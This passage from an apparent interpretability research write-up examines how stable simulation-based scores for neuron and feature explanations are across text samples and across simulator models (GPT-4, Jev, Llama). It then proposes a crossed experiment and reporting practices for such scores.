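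Chen mainly wanted to know whether the position cue in the snippets had distorted the ranking. Jev's scores on the snippets correlated with those of the middle-token rule at 0.51, but they correlated more strongly with Jev's scores on web text, so the planned test didn't show that the cue had reordered the features. The test could have missed a moderate distortion. Chen tried it on artificial rankings that mixed the web-text scores with the middle-token rule, and it detected no problem until the rule made up 60 percent of the mix.

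The high split-half correlations contrast sharply with van der Ben and colleagues' results for random draws. Chen used the same explanations throughout and based each score on several hundred token-level predictions. With this procedure, one simulator can rank features consistently across different samples of similar texts.

Ranking different explanations of the same feature is harder. Neuronpedia had 105 explanations for the 49 features, usually two per feature, and Jev scored all of them on both sets of texts. For 36 features, the same explanation scored highest on both the snippets and the web passages, compared with about 24 expected by chance.

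The best explanation differed between two halves of the same set for 25 to 31 percent of the features. It differed just as often, for 29 percent, between a half of one set and a half of the other. With ten web passages per feature, random variation was too large to tell whether the type of text affected the choice.

Suppose two explanations are ranked differently on two groups of five texts 25 to 31 percent of the time. Lowering that to 10 percent would take roughly 40 to 75 texts per group, assuming that the true differences and random errors are normally distributed and that the error variance is inversely proportional to the number of texts. Most studies that choose explanations by simulation use far fewer texts.

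The two tests plausibly differ because scores are further apart between features than between explanations of one feature. Some features are much easier to explain than others, but rival explanations of one feature often describe nearly the same thing, so a small error can change their order. A high correlation across features therefore doesn't guarantee that a simulator can choose the best explanation of each.

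### The same explanations with different simulators

There seems to be no published rank correlation between two simulators' scores for the same set of neurons. Chen's comparison on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons comes closest, because GPT-4 and Jev had the same explanations and texts. Chen reports the standard errors of both averages and of the average difference, and these are enough to calculate an ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores:

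$$r=\frac{u_1^2+u_2^2-u_d^2}{2u_1u_2}$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the standard errors for the two simulators and $u_d$ is the standard error of the difference. With 0.009 for Jev, 0.010 for GPT-4 and 0.0061 for the difference, the correlation is 0.80. Rounding in the published figures could move it by about 0.02 either way.

If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.80 would mean that the two simulators rank about one pair of neurons in five in opposite orders. This figure is approximate because real scores are skewed. Most of the reversed pairs would have similar scores, and a neuron near the top of one ranking would rarely be near the bottom of the other. The agreement might be lower if the simulators were scored on separate samples of texts, because an unusual text can affect both simulators' scores in the same way when they are scored on the same texts.

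The same calculation for Jev gives a correlation of at least 0.96 between scores from the prompts with two and ten activation levels, although the average score differed by 0.019. This change of prompt therefore mostly affected the average score, while the change from GPT-4 to Jev also affected the ranking. The two simulators also used different read-outs, so the change in ranking may not be due to the models alone.

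Each of these neurons had only one explanation, so the scores can't show whether the same explanation out of several would score highest with both GPT-4 and Jev. Choi and colleagues' comparison of automated and human descriptions gives some evidence. The automated description scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons with the fine-tuned simulator and on 65 with the prompted one. Ignoring ties, the higher-scoring description changed on at least 10 neurons and at most 60. On average, though, the automated descriptions scored higher with both simulators.

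*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports a similar result from comparing SigLIP and CLIP. Changing the simulator shrank the lead of one kind of explanation without reversing it, though a smaller lead could have disappeared.

In tests with text classifiers, the differences between types of explanation were small enough that changing the simulator could change the ranking. Poché and colleagues compared lists of concepts, scores for the importance of individual words, and written reasons, using Qwen, Phi and Gemma as simulators. No type had a consistent advantage across simulators and datasets. This may be partly because explanations added so little to the scores in these tests.

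For *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, people rated how well each of 81 explanations fitted at least five texts, on a scale from 1 to 4. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.69 with fuzzing scores, so explanations that people rated highly tended to score well in simulation, but with many exceptions. People were judging how well an explanation fitted, not predicting activations, so a better simulator wouldn't necessarily agree with them more.

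These results suggest that different simulators tend to give high scores to the same neurons and a higher average score to the same explainer, at least when the difference is large. There is much less evidence that they give the highest score to the same explanation of a particular neuron.

### A crossed experiment

An experiment can separate the terms of the model only if every simulator scores the same explanations on the same texts. It could use 200 neurons with four explanations each: one by a person, one by each of two language models, and one by someone told to make the explanation too broad. Each neuron would have five draws of scoring texts, with five top texts and five random ones in each draw. The explanations must stay the same across draws, and the explainers must not have used any of the scoring texts.

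At least two open-weight simulators from different model families should run all three read-outs. One simulator should come from the same family as one of the explainers, to test whether it favours that explainer's wording. Each simulator should also have a shuffled-explanation control.

This design has 40,000 combinations of explanation and text. At the speed of Chen's run with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all-at-once simulation would take about seven and a half hours on one graphics card. One-at-a-time simulation would need about 2.6 million prompts for 64-token texts, so it might require a smaller sample of neurons.

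The key comparison is between how often the top-scoring explanation changes when one simulator is given a new draw of texts and how often it changes when both the simulator and the draw change. If the rates were 25 and 27 percent, changing the simulator would add little to the ordinary variation between draws. If they were 25 and 40 percent, the two simulators would really rank the explanations differently. Both comparisons should use different draws, because two simulators given the same unrepresentative texts can agree just because they share those texts.

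A similar comparison of rank correlations would show whether the simulators rank the neurons differently. The results for each read-out would also show whether a difference that appears to come from the model is actually due to how it gives its predictions.

### What to report until then

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist for papers that report explanation scores. It covers the source of the texts, how the researchers selected them, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. It omits the simulator, a serious gap given how much score levels depend on it. A paper should also report the simulator's exact version, the full prompt, the read-out, the activation levels and the treatment of failed texts.

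Rescoring even 100 neurons with a simulator from another model family would be a useful check. A paper could then report the change in average score separately from the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. If it uses scores to select explanations, it should also report how often the second simulator selects the same explanation as the first, and how often the first selects the same one again on new texts. Without such a check, a slightly higher score is weak evidence that one explanation is better than another.

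Publishing the predicted and true activations for every token lets other researchers make comparisons that the original researchers didn't plan. Chen could compare Jev with GPT-4 on individual neurons in 2026 only because OpenAI had released this data three years earlier.
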